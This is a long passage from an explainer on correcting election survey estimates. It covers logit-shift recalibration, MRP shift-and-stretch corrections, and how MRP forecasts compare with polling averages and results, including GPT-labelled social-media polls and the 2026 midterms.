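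Rosenman, McCartan and Olivella (2023), in *Recalibration of Predicted Probabilities Using the "Logit Shift"*, show that this correction closely approximates a proper Bayesian update. The exact update treats each prediction as the probability that a voter chose the Democrat, assumes that people vote independently, and updates the probabilities once the total is known. Take two voters with probabilities of 90% and 40%, who together cast one Democratic vote. Either the first voter cast it (0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54) or the second did (0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04), so the first voter's probability rises to 0.54/0.58 = 93%. The logit shift gives 79%, a poor approximation, but the difference nearly vanishes with more voters. In simulations with only 100 voters, the two methods gave almost identical answers. The exact calculation would take far too long for a real electorate.

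Neither method can fix errors that run in opposite directions in different groups. In an example from Rosenman and colleagues, a model predicts 70% Democratic support among Black voters and 30% among white voters, when the true figures are 80% and 20%. If the state is 80% white, the model's total is too Democratic, so the shift lowers both estimates. White support falls to about 24%, closer to the truth, but Black support falls to about 63%, which is 17 points too low instead of 10. The state total is now exactly right, so a correct total is not evidence that the group estimates are accurate. An earlier version of the paper, *Recalibration of Predictive Models as Approximate Probabilistic Updates* (Rosenman and Olivella, 2021), makes the same point about 2020, when Democrats did markedly worse than before among Hispanic voters, a change that a logit shift can't detect by itself.

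Using smaller areas helps because their voters tend to be more alike. At the 2020 census, 39.8% of American adults were in a racial or ethnic minority nationally, but only 35.3% were in the minority in their own county and 12.9% in their own census block. Rosenman and colleagues therefore recommend applying the shift to the smallest areas with published results, and the average precinct, with about 1,000 voters, is easily large enough.

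In *The Geography of Racially Polarized Voting* (2024), Kuriwaki, Ansolabehere and colleagues used calibration to study how racial groups voted in every congressional district. They matched their survey estimates to the district results and to an outside survey, which adds some information about racial groups that is missing from the district totals. National differences between racial groups explained 60% of the variation in voting patterns across districts, and geography explained 30%.

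Calibration can also improve estimates for questions that have no official result. Marble and Clinton, in *Improving Small-Area Estimates of Public Opinion by Calibrating to Known Population Quantities*, model several survey questions together and estimate how strongly the answers go together across counties. If a county needs a shift of δ<sub>1</sub> to match its result for governor, the expected shift for a second question is

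$$\delta_2 = \rho\, \frac{\sigma_2}{\sigma_1}\, \delta_1$$

where ρ is the correlation between the two county effects and σ<sub>1</sub> and σ<sub>2</sub> are their standard deviations. With a correlation of 0.7 and equal standard deviations, a shift of 0.20 for governor implies 0.14 for the other question. Marble and Clinton tested this on Michigan's 2022 referendum on abortion rights, which did have an official result to check against. Calibrating to the governor's race reduced the average error in county estimates for the referendum from 7.0 points to 2.8. But the two votes took place on the same day, so nobody could have used this to forecast either.

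### Carrying the 2016 error into 2020

Shortly before the 2020 election, Isakov and Kuriwaki (2020) examined how the battleground polls would look if corrected for the same kind of error as in 2016, in *Towards Principled Unskewing*. They estimated the 2016 error with Meng's data defect correlation and applied it to polls in 12 states. Their scenario assumed that nonresponse among Trump supporters was about as bad as in 2016, that pollsters had not become much better at correcting for it, and that turnout was similar. They also had to approximate the effect of the polls' weights, which pollsters often don't release. The correction raised Trump's two-party share by about a point in the median state and doubled the uncertainty.

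Isakov and Kuriwaki's correction was in the right direction but too small. According to an early tally by Pew Research Center, polls in 12 battleground states overstated the Democratic lead by about 4 points on average, or the Democratic share by about 2 points. The correction would have removed roughly half of that error. Before the election, a correction that was too large had seemed at least as likely, because some pollsters had already changed their weighting since 2016, as Coronell Uribe (2020) noted at the time in *Harvard Researchers Warn 2016 Polling Mistakes Serve as a 'Cautionary Tale'*.

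### A shift and a stretch

Metrick and Wang applied the idea to MRP. They estimated a correction from the 2020 presidential election and used it unchanged for 2024, with the Cooperative Election Study as the survey in both years. They kept only respondents who had voted according to voter files and who said they voted for one of the two major candidates. That left 26,951 people in 2020 and 22,061 in 2024, with a median across the 436 districts of 62 and 50 people per district, respectively.

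Their regression predicts a Republican vote from age, gender, race, education and region, with an extra effect for each district. It also uses the previous presidential result in the state and district, and the strength of that relationship can differ between racial groups. The frame has 120 cells per district (four age groups, two genders, three racial groups and five levels of education).

The uncorrected estimates understated the Republican two-party share by 16 to 18 points on average in both elections, and by more in Republican districts. The 2024 pattern implies an error of about 11 points in a district that voted 30% Republican and about 25 points in one that voted 70% Republican. This combines a partisan bias with attenuation, so the correction has one parameter for each:

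$$\text{logit}(\theta') = \frac{\text{logit}(\theta) - b}{1 - \lambda}$$

Here θ is the uncorrected Republican share and θ′ is the corrected one. The shift *b* moves every district in the same direction, and the stretch λ then moves the districts apart. Metrick and Wang estimated *b* = −0.752 and λ = 0.275 from the 2020 results.

Suppose the uncorrected estimate for a district is 35% Republican.

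1. The log-odds of 35% are −0.619.
2. Subtracting *b* gives −0.619 + 0.752 = 0.133, which is 53.3%.
3. Dividing by 1 − 0.275 = 0.725 gives 0.183, which is 54.6%.

The correction turns a heavy Republican defeat into a comfortable win. Nearly all of the change comes from the shift, because it leaves the district close to 50%, where the stretch has little effect. The stretch matters more for estimates that are farther from 50% after the shift. For example, the shift raises an estimate of 20% to 34.7%, and the stretch then lowers it to 29.4%. The shift raises an estimate of 50% to 68.0%, and the stretch raises it further to 73.8%.

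Metrick and Wang chose the two values so that the 2020 errors had no linear or quadratic relationship with the actual results. Even a well-calibrated forecast pulls strongholds somewhat toward the average, so removing the whole pattern stretches the estimates a little too far. This probably adds little error. In 2020 the corrected estimates had a typical (root-mean-square) error of 4.6 points. If the district results had a standard deviation of 15 points, the ideal correction would have made the spread of the estimates about 9% narrower and reduced the error to 4.4 points.

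### What carried over to 2024

For comparison, Metrick and Wang also tried a correction that shifts and stretches the percentages themselves instead of their log-odds. They again estimated it from 2020, and applied both versions to the same posterior draws for 2024:

| | Log-odds scale | Share scale |
|---|---:|---:|
| Districts inside their 95% interval | 98.2% | 91.5% |
| Districts where the Republican did better than the interval | 7 | 37 |
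| Districts where the Republican did worse than the interval | 1 | 0 |
| Typical (root-mean-square) error | 4.09 points | 5.80 points |
| Average understatement of the Republican share | 1.62 points | 3.42 points |

The share-scale version fails mainly in Democratic districts, where it leaves the Republican estimates too low. It can also produce impossible figures. With the 2020 values, it would turn an uncorrected estimate of 65% into 102%. The log-odds version keeps every estimate between 0% and 100%, and its curve fits the errors better. It removed 69% of the curvature that a straight-line correction leaves in the 2024 errors.

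The correction reduced the average error from about 18 points to 1.6, but the estimates were still too Democratic on average, by far more than chance would explain across 436 districts. The same correction had left almost no average error in 2020, when Metrick and Wang fitted it, so something changed between the elections.

The intervals were wider than they needed to be, which makes their high coverage less reassuring. About 22 districts should fall outside accurate 95% intervals, but only eight did. The intervals were also too wide to call many competitive districts. In New York's 3rd district, the corrected estimate was 40.0% Republican, with an interval from 30.1% to 50.7%, and the result of 52.2% still fell outside it.

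None of the eight estimators that Metrick and Wang compare simply repeats the last result. Among the districts inside their intervals, the median swing from 2020 to 2024 was only 2.2 points, so repeating the 2020 result would have missed by about that much in a typical district. If the corrected survey's errors were roughly normal, their median size was about 2.8 points. The correction makes a very biased survey usable, but in this election the survey may have added little to what forecasters already knew from the old results.

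Metrick and Wang used votes that people reported having cast and voter files that confirmed their turnout, so this was not a real forecast either. A forecaster would have had only stated intentions and a likely-voter model, both of which add errors.

### Why the uncorrected error is so large

An average error of 16 to 18 points is not typical of published MRP estimates. The Cooperative Election Study's *CES estimates on the 2024 presidential election*, based on pre-election interviews, had Kamala Harris ahead by 51% to 47% among likely voters nationally. That puts Trump on 48.0% of the two-party vote, less than 3 points below the roughly 50.8% he received.

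Metrick and Wang left out most of what keeps MRP estimates close to the election result. Their regression does not use the survey's weights or include respondents' past vote or party identification, which could correct a shortage of Republicans within demographic groups. Past district results don't correct this shortage because they describe the district, not the respondents. The simplified census frame adds further errors.

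Poststratification seems to have made the bias worse. Metrick and Wang estimate that in a tied district in 2020, 37.5% of the unweighted respondents would have been Republican. Their MRP estimate for the same district would have been about 32%, since their correction raises that figure to 50%. The likely reason is that the sample had too many older and white voters compared with the frame, which partly offset its shortage of Republicans until poststratification corrected the demographics.

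The survey's own weights would have raised the Republican share in the tied district from 37.5% to about 45%, because on average they count a Republican respondent 1.375 times as much as a Democratic one. In log-odds, that closes 0.319 of the total gap of 0.511, or 62%.

A forecaster might not be able to count on that 62%. Metrick and Wang treat the weights as based only on pre-election information, but according to Chooi the 2024 weights use that year's presidential vote. If the 2020 weights were made the same way, some of the improvement came from knowing the result. This problem doesn't affect the shift and stretch, which Metrick and Wang applied to the unweighted model.

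### Correcting each cell instead

People decide individually whether to answer a survey, so it seems more natural to correct each cell before averaging than to correct the district estimate afterwards. Metrick and Wang tried correcting the cells in two ways, and set out in advance what would count as an improvement.

The first version adds the same shift to every cell, averages the cells and then stretches the district estimates. This differs from the original correction. Suppose half of a district's voters are in a cell that is 10% Republican and half in one that is 60% Republican, for an average of 35%. Adding 0.752 to the district's log-odds gives 53.3%. Adding it to each cell gives 19.1% and 76.1%, which average 47.6%, and the correction shrinks further as the cells differ more.

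A larger shift can make up for this on average, but it is still too small in districts with very different groups of voters. In the test, the forecasts still understated Republicans more in districts with larger Black populations. The typical error rose from 4.09 to 4.35 points, and the Republican's result was above the interval in 13 districts instead of seven.

The second version, which Metrick and Wang designed while their frame still had the old district lines, lets the shift depend on a district's Black population. They had decided to rely on it only if the 2020 and 2024 errors showed the same pattern, and the errors did not. This version overcorrected badly, with a typical error of 4.62 points. In all 11 districts where the result fell outside the forecast interval, the Republican did worse than forecast.

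The problem was partly technical. Metrick and Wang fitted the extra term so that errors were unrelated to Black population among districts with similar *results*, but judged it among districts with similar *estimates*. This version met the first condition exactly but did not meet the second, even in 2020.

Despite these failures, a common cell-level shift would be exactly right if Republicans in every cell answered at the same relative rate and the cell predictions and frame were accurate. The district-level correction probably does better here because it also compensates for other faults in the model and frame.

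### Will the survey be wrong in the same way again?

Subtracting an old error reduces the new one only if the new error has the same sign and is more than half as large. If a survey overstated the Democrats by 4 points last time and by 3 this time, the corrected forecast understates them by 1 point. If the new error is only 1 point, the corrected forecast understates them by 3.

The raw Cooperative Election Study passes this test easily, because its bias was very large in both years and changed little. Chooi's correction also worked over the eight years from 2016 to 2024. But pollsters have already removed most of the stable part of the bias from published polls, and the bias that remains may change as much as it persists. The table uses the errors in the Democratic lead from Pasek and colleagues' review of the 2024 polls. Positive numbers mean the polls overstated the Democrats.

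| Election | Published error | After subtracting the previous election's error | After subtracting the error from four years earlier |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2018 | +0.1 | −3.0 | – |
| 2020 | +4.6 | +4.5 | +1.5 |
| 2022 | −0.6 | −5.2 | −0.7 |
| 2024 | +2.7 | +3.3 | −1.9 |

Subtracting each election's error from the next forecast would have doubled the average error, from 2.0 points to 4.0. Comparing only elections of the same type, presidential or midterm, would have worked better, but that leaves just three cases. In the 2026 midterms, when national polls understated the Democratic lead by about 5 points, subtracting the 2024 error would have increased the miss to nearly 8 points.

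The direction of the error can depend on which candidate's share the forecaster corrects. According to *Post-2024 U.S. Presidential Election Analysis of Election and Poll Data* (2025), polls understated the Republican in nearly every state in both 2016 and 2020. In blue states, they also understated the Democrat in 2016 but tended to overstate the Democrat in 2020. Correcting the Democratic share in those states by the 2016 error would have moved the 2020 estimates further from the result. Using two-party shares would avoid some of this problem.

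Pollsters also change their methods after a bad election. Suppose a pollster overstated the Democrats by 3 points and then adopts past-vote weighting, which removes 2 of those points. A forecaster who still subtracts 3 will now understate the Democrats by 2. Morris (2026) notes in *All polls are models now* that the New York Times/Siena poll recently switched to a weighting procedure called energy balancing, so its earlier errors may not predict its next ones well. New methods do not always prevent another miss. John Lapinski, the director of elections at NBC News, told Penn Today that the changes to weighting after 2016 seemed to work in 2018, before the polls missed again in 2020. An academic survey that keeps its design is a better candidate for correction, but Metrick and Wang's correction would need a new estimate if the Cooperative Election Study started recruiting differently.

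The parties' coalitions also change. In 2020, Metrick and Wang's corrected estimates were too Republican in heavily Hispanic districts. Among districts with similar estimates, the error was about 3 points larger where the Hispanic share was 30 points higher. In 2024 the difference was only 0.7 points. Three of the seven districts where the Republican outperformed the interval were in the top tenth for swing toward Trump. Metrick and Wang suggest that a panel is least likely to have recruited a party's newest supporters, which would make a correction weakest where votes are changing fastest. But two of the seven swung less than the median district, so changing coalitions can't explain every miss.

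The evidence on the shift and stretch comes from a single pair of elections, with Trump as the Republican candidate in both. It's not clear how much of the bias would remain without him. In Coronell Uribe's article, Kuriwaki says the 2016 polls had similar errors for other Republican candidates, which suggests that the problem was not limited to Trump. The bias has also changed direction over time, since the CBS telephone polls of 1988 contained too many Republicans. Metrick and Wang say the data exist to repeat their test on every pair of consecutive presidential elections since 2008, which would give four tests instead of one and include a pair without Trump.

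## How do MRP estimates compare with polling averages and with results?

Before an election, forecasters often compare an MRP estimate with a polling average. Averages are more reliable than most single polls, but they also contain errors, and an MRP estimate can match an average because both contain the same error.

### How a polling average works

An aggregator collects the published polls of a race, adjusts them and gives some more weight than others. RacetotheWH gives more weight to recent polls, large samples and pollsters with a good record, as Phillips explains in *Explore the 2026 House Map*. It also corrects for each pollster's past bias and gives less weight to campaigns' internal polls. RealClearPolling and FiftyPlusOne also published averages in 2026. FiveThirtyEight, the benchmark in most of the studies below, closed in 2025.

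A simple version of the calculation is

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,(y_i - h_{j[i]})}{\sum_i w_i}$$

where *y*<sub>i</sub> is the Democratic share in poll *i* and *w*<sub>i</sub> is the poll's weight. The *house effect* *h*<sub>j[i]</sub> is how far the pollster's figures usually lie above or below those of other pollsters. In the invented example below, the weight is the square root of the sample size, halved for every five days since the poll.

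| Poll | Democratic share | House effect | Adjusted share | Respondents | Age | Weight |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 54% | +1 | 53% | 1,600 | 10 days | 10 |
| 2 | 51% | 0 | 51% | 900 | 5 days | 15 |
| 3 | 49% | −1 | 50% | 400 | New | 20 |

If three polls show 53%, 51% and 50% and have weights of 10, 15 and 20, their weighted average is (10 × 53 + 15 × 51 + 20 × 50)/45 = 51.0%, while their plain average is 51.3%. If a state has no recent polls, an aggregator can adjust its older ones using the trend elsewhere. An old poll with the Democrat on 50% would count as 52% if national polls had since moved 2 points in the party's favour.

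House effects compare pollsters with each other, so they can't reveal an error that all pollsters share. If all three polls were 2 points too Democratic, their house effects would be the same and the average would be 2 points too high. Lauderdale, Bailey and colleagues (2017) write in *Model-Based Pre-Election Polling for National and Sub-National Outcomes* that averaging replaces the assumption that one pollster is unbiased with the assumption that the average pollster is.

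### Errors that averaging can't remove

That assumption often fails. *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls* (Shirani-Mehr et al., 2018) compared 4,221 polls from the last three weeks of 608 state-level races with the results. The typical (root-mean-square) error was about 3.5 points, roughly twice what most stated margins of error implied. Polls of the same race also tended to miss in the same direction, with a shared error of about 1.5 points on average.

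If the shared errors are roughly normal, an average size of 1.5 points corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.9. The errors that differ from poll to poll must then have a standard deviation of about 3.0 to produce the total of 3.5. Averaging shrinks only the errors that differ between polls, so with 20 equally good polls the typical error falls to √(1.9² + 3.0²/20) = 2.0 points, and adding more polls cannot bring it below 1.9.

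Pollsters share errors partly because many of them weight to the same census totals and the same past result, and use similar rules to decide who is likely to vote. After polls undercounted Democrats in the 2025 elections, RealClearPolling's *How Polls Undercounted Democratic Support on Tuesday* (2025) warned that samples that had worked reasonably well in 2024 would not work in the midterms, when Trump would not be on the ballot. Morris likewise argued in September 2026 that the way pollsters were making their samples politically representative might lead them to underestimate Democrats. An MRP model that uses the same population totals and past vote can easily have the same error.

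### Making the comparison fair

An MRP estimate and a polling average can differ even if both are accurate. If the MRP fieldwork ended ten days before the average's last poll, opinion may have changed in between. The two should also differ if one describes registered voters and the other likely voters.

Undecided voters can inflate a polling average's error when each candidate's share is compared with the result. *Predicting 2016 State Presidential Election Results with a National Tracking Poll* (Kiewiet de Jonge and Langer, 2017) compares its MRP estimates with several polling averages. HuffPost's final national average had Hillary Clinton on 45.7% and Donald Trump on 40.8%, which left 13.5% for other candidates and the undecided. Other candidates received less than 6% of the vote. The typical error in Trump's state shares was 6.9 points for HuffPost and 3.5 for MRP, but many of the points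 HuffPost missed belonged to people who had not yet chosen a candidate. The two-party lead avoids most of this problem. On that measure, the typical errors were 7.1 points for HuffPost and 4.6 for MRP, so MRP was still more accurate, but by a smaller ratio.

The two forecasts also need to cover the same areas, since a pollster that works only in competitive states avoids the places where forecast errors are often largest. Most figures in the rest of this section are errors in the lead, which are about twice as large as errors in one party's share.

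### Five measures in four states

Let *e*<sub>s</sub> be the estimate minus the result in state *s*, and let *S* be the number of states. The usual measures are:

- **Mean signed error:** Σ*e*<sub>s</sub>/*S*, the partisan bias.
- **Mean absolute error:** Σ|*e*<sub>s</sub>|/*S*, the average size of the errors in either direction.
- **Root mean squared error (RMSE):** √(Σ*e*<sub>s</sub>²/*S*), which gives extra weight to large errors.
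- **Slope:** the change in the estimate that goes with a one-point change in the result.
- **Coverage:** the share of states where the result falls inside the forecast's interval.

The next table applies them to the Democratic two-party share in four invented states. The MRP intervals extend 2.5 points on either side of the estimate, and the polling average's intervals extend 4.5.

| State | Result | MRP | Polling average |
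|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 40 | 43 | 41 |
| B | 48 | 49 | 52 |
| C | 52 | 54 | 51 |
| D | 60 | 60 | 62 |
| **Mean signed error** | | **+1.5** | **+1.5** |
| **Mean absolute error** | | **1.5** | **2.0** |
| **RMSE** | | **1.9** | **2.3** |
| **Slope** | | **0.87** | **1.00** |
| **Coverage** | | **75%** | **100%** |

MRP has smaller errors than the polling average and predicts every winner correctly, while the average gets state B wrong. The average has a slope of exactly 1, and it has better coverage because its intervals are wide. Both forecasts have the same partisan bias.

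The squared RMSE is the squared mean signed error plus the variance of the errors around that mean. This is 1.5² + 1.25 = 3.5 for MRP and 1.5² + 3.25 = 5.5 for the polling average. The first term is the same for both, so MRP's advantage here comes entirely from placing the states more accurately relative to each other.

### The gap from the average

MRP's error in any state is the sum of two parts:

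$$\text{MRP} - \text{result} = (\text{MRP} - \text{average}) + (\text{average} - \text{result})$$

Before the election, a forecaster can see only the first part.

| State | MRP minus average | Average minus result | MRP minus result |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | +2 | +1 | +3 |
| B | −3 | +4 | +1 |
| C | +3 | −1 | +2 |
| D | −2 | +2 | 0 |
| **Mean** | **0** | **+1.5** | **+1.5** |

Both forecasts are 1.5 points too Democratic on average, so the mean gap between them is zero even though the MRP model has a partisan bias. The gaps in individual states are also a poor guide to MRP's error. In state B, MRP differs from the polling average by 3 points but is much closer to the result.

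Comparing slopes can also mislead. When the four MRP estimates are regressed on the polling average instead of the results, the slope falls from 0.87 to 0.80. Even a perfect forecast would have a slope of only 0.94 against this average, because some of the average's variation between states is noise that the forecast would not reproduce.

If the true shares have variance *V* and the polling average adds independent noise with variance *N*, regressing a perfect forecast on the average gives a slope of *V*/(*V* + *N*). If the true shares have a standard deviation of 10 points across states and the noise has a standard deviation of 3 points, the slope is 100/109 = 0.92. Among competitive states, where the true shares have a standard deviation of only 3 points, the slope is 0.5. A forecaster who took that slope as a sign that the estimates were too close together, and spread them out to compensate,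 would make a perfect forecast worse.

### YouGov's forecasts in 2016 and 2017

YouGov published MRP estimates before the 2016 British referendum on leaving the European Union, the 2016 American presidential election and the 2017 British general election. Lauderdale and colleagues, who built the models, compared the estimates for all three votes with the results.

| | EU referendum, 2016 | US president, 2016 | British election, 2017 |
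|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Survey responses | 48,738 | 81,246 | 55,707 |
| Error in the national lead | 2.6 points toward Remain | 1.7 toward Clinton | 0.9 toward the Conservatives |
| Slope of local estimates on results | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Areas inside their interval | 72% | 55% | 86% |

The national errors are small for elections as close as these. The intervals were clearly too narrow, although Lauderdale and colleagues had added random error to allow for problems outside the model. Some flattening of the slopes is normal, but they attributed part of it to similar people voting differently in different places.

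They also replaced the predicted turnout in each area with the actual turnout. This cut the error in the referendum from 2.6 points to 1.8. In 2017 it changed the estimated Conservative lead from 3.4 points to 2.2, when the actual lead was 2.5. It changed the American lead by only 0.1 points. The test can't detect mistakes about which groups vote within an area, and those may be more serious.

In the 2016 presidential election, YouGov's MRP estimates of the lead in each state had a root-mean-square error (RMSE) of 7.3 points. The best aggregators, including FiveThirtyEight and *The New York Times*, had an RMSE of 7.0, so one company's panel provided nearly as much information as all the public polls together. Adding the actual national swing to each state's 2012 result would have given an RMSE of 7.5. This is a demanding benchmark because nobody knew that swing before the election, but the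 similar errors suggest that neither MRP nor the averages captured much of the difference in swing between states.

MRP has a clearer advantage in Britain, where few constituencies have polls of their own. For 2017, the benchmark in the table adds the actual swing in England, Scotland or Wales to each party's 2015 share. Hanretty's pre-election forecast pooled the public national and regional polls.

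| Forecast for 2017 | Winners called correctly | Conservative RMSE | Labour RMSE | Liberal Democrat RMSE |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| YouGov's MRP | 92.9% | 4.4 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| Uniform swing with the actual swings | 91.8% | 5.4 | 4.1 | 3.8 |
| Hanretty's pooled polls | 86.2% | 5.3 | 6.1 | 3.7 |

These are errors in each party's share, not the lead. MRP predicted the winner correctly in about 42 more of the 632 seats than the pooled polls did, but in only seven more than uniform swing calculated with hindsight. Uniform swing was more accurate than MRP for Labour.

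YouGov underestimated the number of Conservative seats in three consecutive general elections. In 2017 it projected 302 and the party won 317 (318 with the Speaker's), even though the model slightly overstated the party's lead in votes. In 2019 its final projection was 339 and the result was 365, and in 2024 it forecast 102 and the result was 121. A comparison of absolute errors would not show this pattern, but three elections are too few to establish a lasting bias, and YouGov changed the model in between.

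### A telephone poll in 2016

Kiewiet de Jonge and Langer obtained more accurate estimates for 2016 from a much smaller sample. They used an ABC News and *Washington Post* tracking poll of 9,485 randomly selected adults, interviewed by telephone over 18 days. The median state had 133 respondents, and Alaska had six. The regression used respondents' gender, age, education and race, but not their past vote or party. It also included each state's 2012 result and its shares of Black, Hispanic and white evangelical Protestant residents.

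The turnout estimate included only people who were registered, had voted in 2012, and had either already voted or said they definitely would. It was still too high, at 60.9% of adults compared with the actual 54.7%. However, the errors in state turnout were unrelated to Clinton's lead, so they probably did little to favour either candidate nationally.

| Forecast for 2016 | Winners correct | RMSE, all states | RMSE, battleground states |
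|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Kiewiet de Jonge and Langer's MRP | 50 of 51 | 5.8 | 2.5 |
| FiveThirtyEight | 46 of 51 | 7.1 | 3.9 |
| HuffPost | 46 of 51 | 7.1 | 4.5 |
| YouGov's MRP | 43 of 51 | 7.6 | 5.5 |

Predicting that every state would vote as it did in 2012 would have been right in 45 of 51 contests, because six states switched parties. Published scores also depend on what each study compares. Lauderdale and colleagues report an RMSE of 7.3 for YouGov and 10.7 for HuffPost, while the other study reports 7.6 and 7.1, perhaps because the two studies used different HuffPost figures or handled states with few polls differently.

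The published estimates for 14 battleground states make it possible to separate partisan bias from other errors. Positive errors favour Clinton.

| | MRP | HuffPost average |
|---|---:|---:|
| Mean signed error | +0.8 | +3.7 |
| Mean absolute error | 2.2 | 3.8 |
| RMSE | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| Standard deviation of errors around their mean | 2.4 | 2.5 |

Nearly all of MRP's advantage came from its smaller partisan bias. With the mean error removed, the two forecasts placed the states relative to each other about equally well. In Wisconsin, the polling average had Clinton ahead by 6.1 points, MRP had Trump ahead by 0.2, and Trump won by 0.8. The 6.3-point gap between the forecasts came from error in the average, although before the election it would have looked like a serious MRP error.

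The comparison can't show how much of this improvement came from MRP, because the telephone poll used the same methods everywhere while the polling average drew on state polls of uneven quality. Kiewiet de Jonge and Langer credit the survey's quality as well as the model.

The researchers developed the model during the campaign but didn't publish its estimates before the election. They made small changes afterwards, which they say had little effect. Without state-level predictors, the model called 45 states correctly, and with only the 2012 vote it called 47. It would have called all 51 if they had left out the first four days of interviews, so fairly minor decisions can change the number of winners called correctly.

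Much the same approach, applied to earlier tracking polls, gave between 47 and 49 correct winners in each election from 2000 to 2012, but its errors were less consistently small. For 2008, the model had Barack Obama ahead by 12.0 points nationally, nearly 5 more than his actual lead, and its state RMSE was 8.2.

### Reading votes from Twitter in 2020

Two studies replaced survey interviews with social-media accounts. In *Artificially Intelligent Opinion Polling*, Cerina and Duch (2023) collected tweets that mentioned Joe Biden or Donald Trump during the 2020 campaign. They gave OpenAI's language model GPT-3.5 each user's profile and recent tweets, and asked it to choose the most likely category for characteristics such as age, education, past vote and current vote. They then used the answers in MRP in place of survey responses.

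Twitter had too many Democrats, even among people with similar demographics, so Cerina and Duch adjusted for selection on the vote itself. For each candidate, the regression includes the term

$$\log\left(\frac{n_1/N_1}{n_0/N_0}\right)$$

where *n*<sub>1</sub> and *n*<sub>0</sub> are the numbers of the candidate's supporters and of everyone else in the sample, and *N*<sub>1</sub> and *N*<sub>0</sub> are their numbers in the population. It is essentially the logit(*R*) from the earlier model of nonresponse. Fitting the regression with this term and leaving it out of the predictions removes the estimated excess of supporters.

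Suppose 65% of the sample supports the Democrat but the true figure is 52%. The adjustment term is the difference in log odds, 0.62 − 0.08 = 0.54. Subtracting it from each cell's log odds lowers a predicted 65% support to 52%, and a predicted 40% to 28%.

Nobody knows the true figure before an election, so Cerina and Duch used FiveThirtyEight's national estimates. This meant the national level of their own estimates was not independent of the polls. The adjustment also assumes that only the vote affects selection into the sample. If the sample is too Democratic partly because it is young, poststratification corrects for age, and the adjustment then corrects for some of the same imbalance again.

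| Forecast for 2020 | Signed error in Biden's lead | RMSE | Coverage of 90% intervals |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-3.5, ten tweets per user (4,453 users) | +5 | 6 | 65% |
| GPT-3.5, five tweets per user (29,276 users) | +9 | 10 | 14% |
| Human readers (4,293 users) | +9 | 11 | 47% |
| Same model on a high-quality academic survey | 0 | 3 | 100% |
| FiveThirtyEight | +4 | 5 | 88% |
| Uniform swing with the actual national swing | −1 | 3 | – |

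The ten-tweet version did almost as well as FiveThirtyEight but had almost the same partisan bias. Of the 5 points, about 1 is the gap from FiveThirtyEight and about 4 are FiveThirtyEight's own error. The adjustment may have carried the average's error into the new estimates. The larger sample did worse because it had less information on each person. Its intervals were narrow and missed most results.

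A better test of what the tweets added is whether the estimates predicted how states had changed since 2016. The ten-tweet version explained 22% of the variation between states in the Democratic swing, compared with 62% for FiveThirtyEight.

GPT-3.5's training data ran to September 2021, so the data probably included the election result. Cerina and Duch acknowledge that this could have made the model's labels fit the outcome better than those of the human readers. The two sets of labels agreed well on the 2020 vote but poorly on household income. Without records of how the users voted, it is impossible to tell whether GPT-3.5 labeled the tweets more accurately than the human readers or drew on information from after the election.

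### PoSSUM in 2024

Cerina's later *PoSSUM* project avoided this problem by polling during the 2024 campaign with a version of GPT-4o whose training data ended in October 2023. He published the polls before the election, and the final one used 1,054 accounts on X, formerly Twitter, from October 17 to 26. He found politically active users by searching for the candidates' names, and others by searching for trending topics. Quotas for sex, age, income, race and 2020 vote limited how many people of each type entered the sample.

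The frame started from the American Community Survey. Cerina added 2020 vote using the 2022 Cooperative Election Study, then raked the frame to each state's demographics and past result. The regression also used 2020 state results, and one of the four prompts for inferring a user's vote gave GPT-4o the previous result in that user's state. The estimates therefore drew on 2020 election data as well as users' posts.

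PoSSUM called 50 of 51 contests correctly with about 20 users per state, missing only Nevada, but applying a uniform swing to the 2020 results would have done as well. Six states changed hands after 2020, so copying the old results would have scored 45. Biden won those six by 0.2 to 2.8 points in 2020, and his next-smallest lead was 7.1 points, in Minnesota. Shifting every state's 2020 margin toward Trump by any amount between 2.8 and 7.1 points would therefore have called all 51 correctly. A shift of 2.5 points, PoSSUM's own estimate of the national swing, would have called 50.

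PoSSUM did less well on the size of its errors. It understated Trump's lead by 2.6 points on average, with an RMSE of 7.3. Removing the average error would reduce the RMSE only to about 6.8. Cerina attributes much of the error to attenuation in uncompetitive states, although the model included an interaction between a person's past vote and their state's past vote to reduce it. Only 61% of results fell inside the 90% intervals.

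In the seven swing states, PoSSUM's RMSE was about 3 points and its bias against Trump was 1.2 points. It ranked the states well overall, with a rank correlation of 0.97, but that ranking includes easy distinctions, such as Wyoming from Vermont, that anyone could have made from the 2020 result. Among the seven swing states, the correlation was negative.

Cerina compared PoSSUM with each pollster in the states that pollster had covered. PoSSUM's RMSE was about the same as the average pollster's. It was 1.1 points lower than YouGov's and 0.5 lower than New York Times/Siena's, but 1.4 points higher than Emerson's and 2.2 higher than AtlasIntel's. The dates differed because he used each pollster's latest poll, while PoSSUM had stopped on October 26.

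Among Hispanic voters, PoSSUM estimated that the margin shifted 1.1 points toward Trump, while the polling average showed a shift of 18.9 points. The average could itself be wrong, but a gap this large probably reflects a real error in PoSSUM, which also underestimated Trump in Arizona and Nevada. Cerina suspects that GPT-4o labelled some right-leaning Hispanic users as white. If so, MRP would assign their votes to the wrong cells, and an accurate census frame could not correct the mistake.

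The estimates were sensitive to which users the sample included. GPT-4o scored how speculative each of its answers was, and Cerina tried excluding everyone with a highly speculative answer on any variable in the model, which left 377 users in the final poll. The partisan bias shrank, but attenuation became much worse. The smaller sample explains some of this, but the exclusions also changed the sample's makeup, because people with little interest in voting were harder to classify. Cerina didn't test how much the estimates depended on the frame.

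### The 2026 midterms

Focaldata's *US midterm elections 2026*, published on election day, combined about 30,000 of the company's own interviews with public polls and "fundamentals" (predictors other than polls). It projected 237 Democratic seats in the House, with a 90% range of 225 to 251, and an average of 51.5 in the Senate. The Democrats won both chambers, which was the forecast's most likely outcome, but their 56 Senate seats were 4.5 more than the projected average.

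Focaldata's errors in the six closest Senate races seem to have been shared across states. It gave the Democrats a 75% chance in Maine, 62% in Texas and Ohio, and between 38% and 45% in Kansas, Iowa and Alaska. The Democrats won all six, which would have had only about a 2% chance of happening if the races had been independent. Focaldata's simulations allowed for national polling errors, so its own estimate of the chance of a sweep must have been higher. Because the forecast combines several kinds of evidence, its error is weak evidence about MRP alone.

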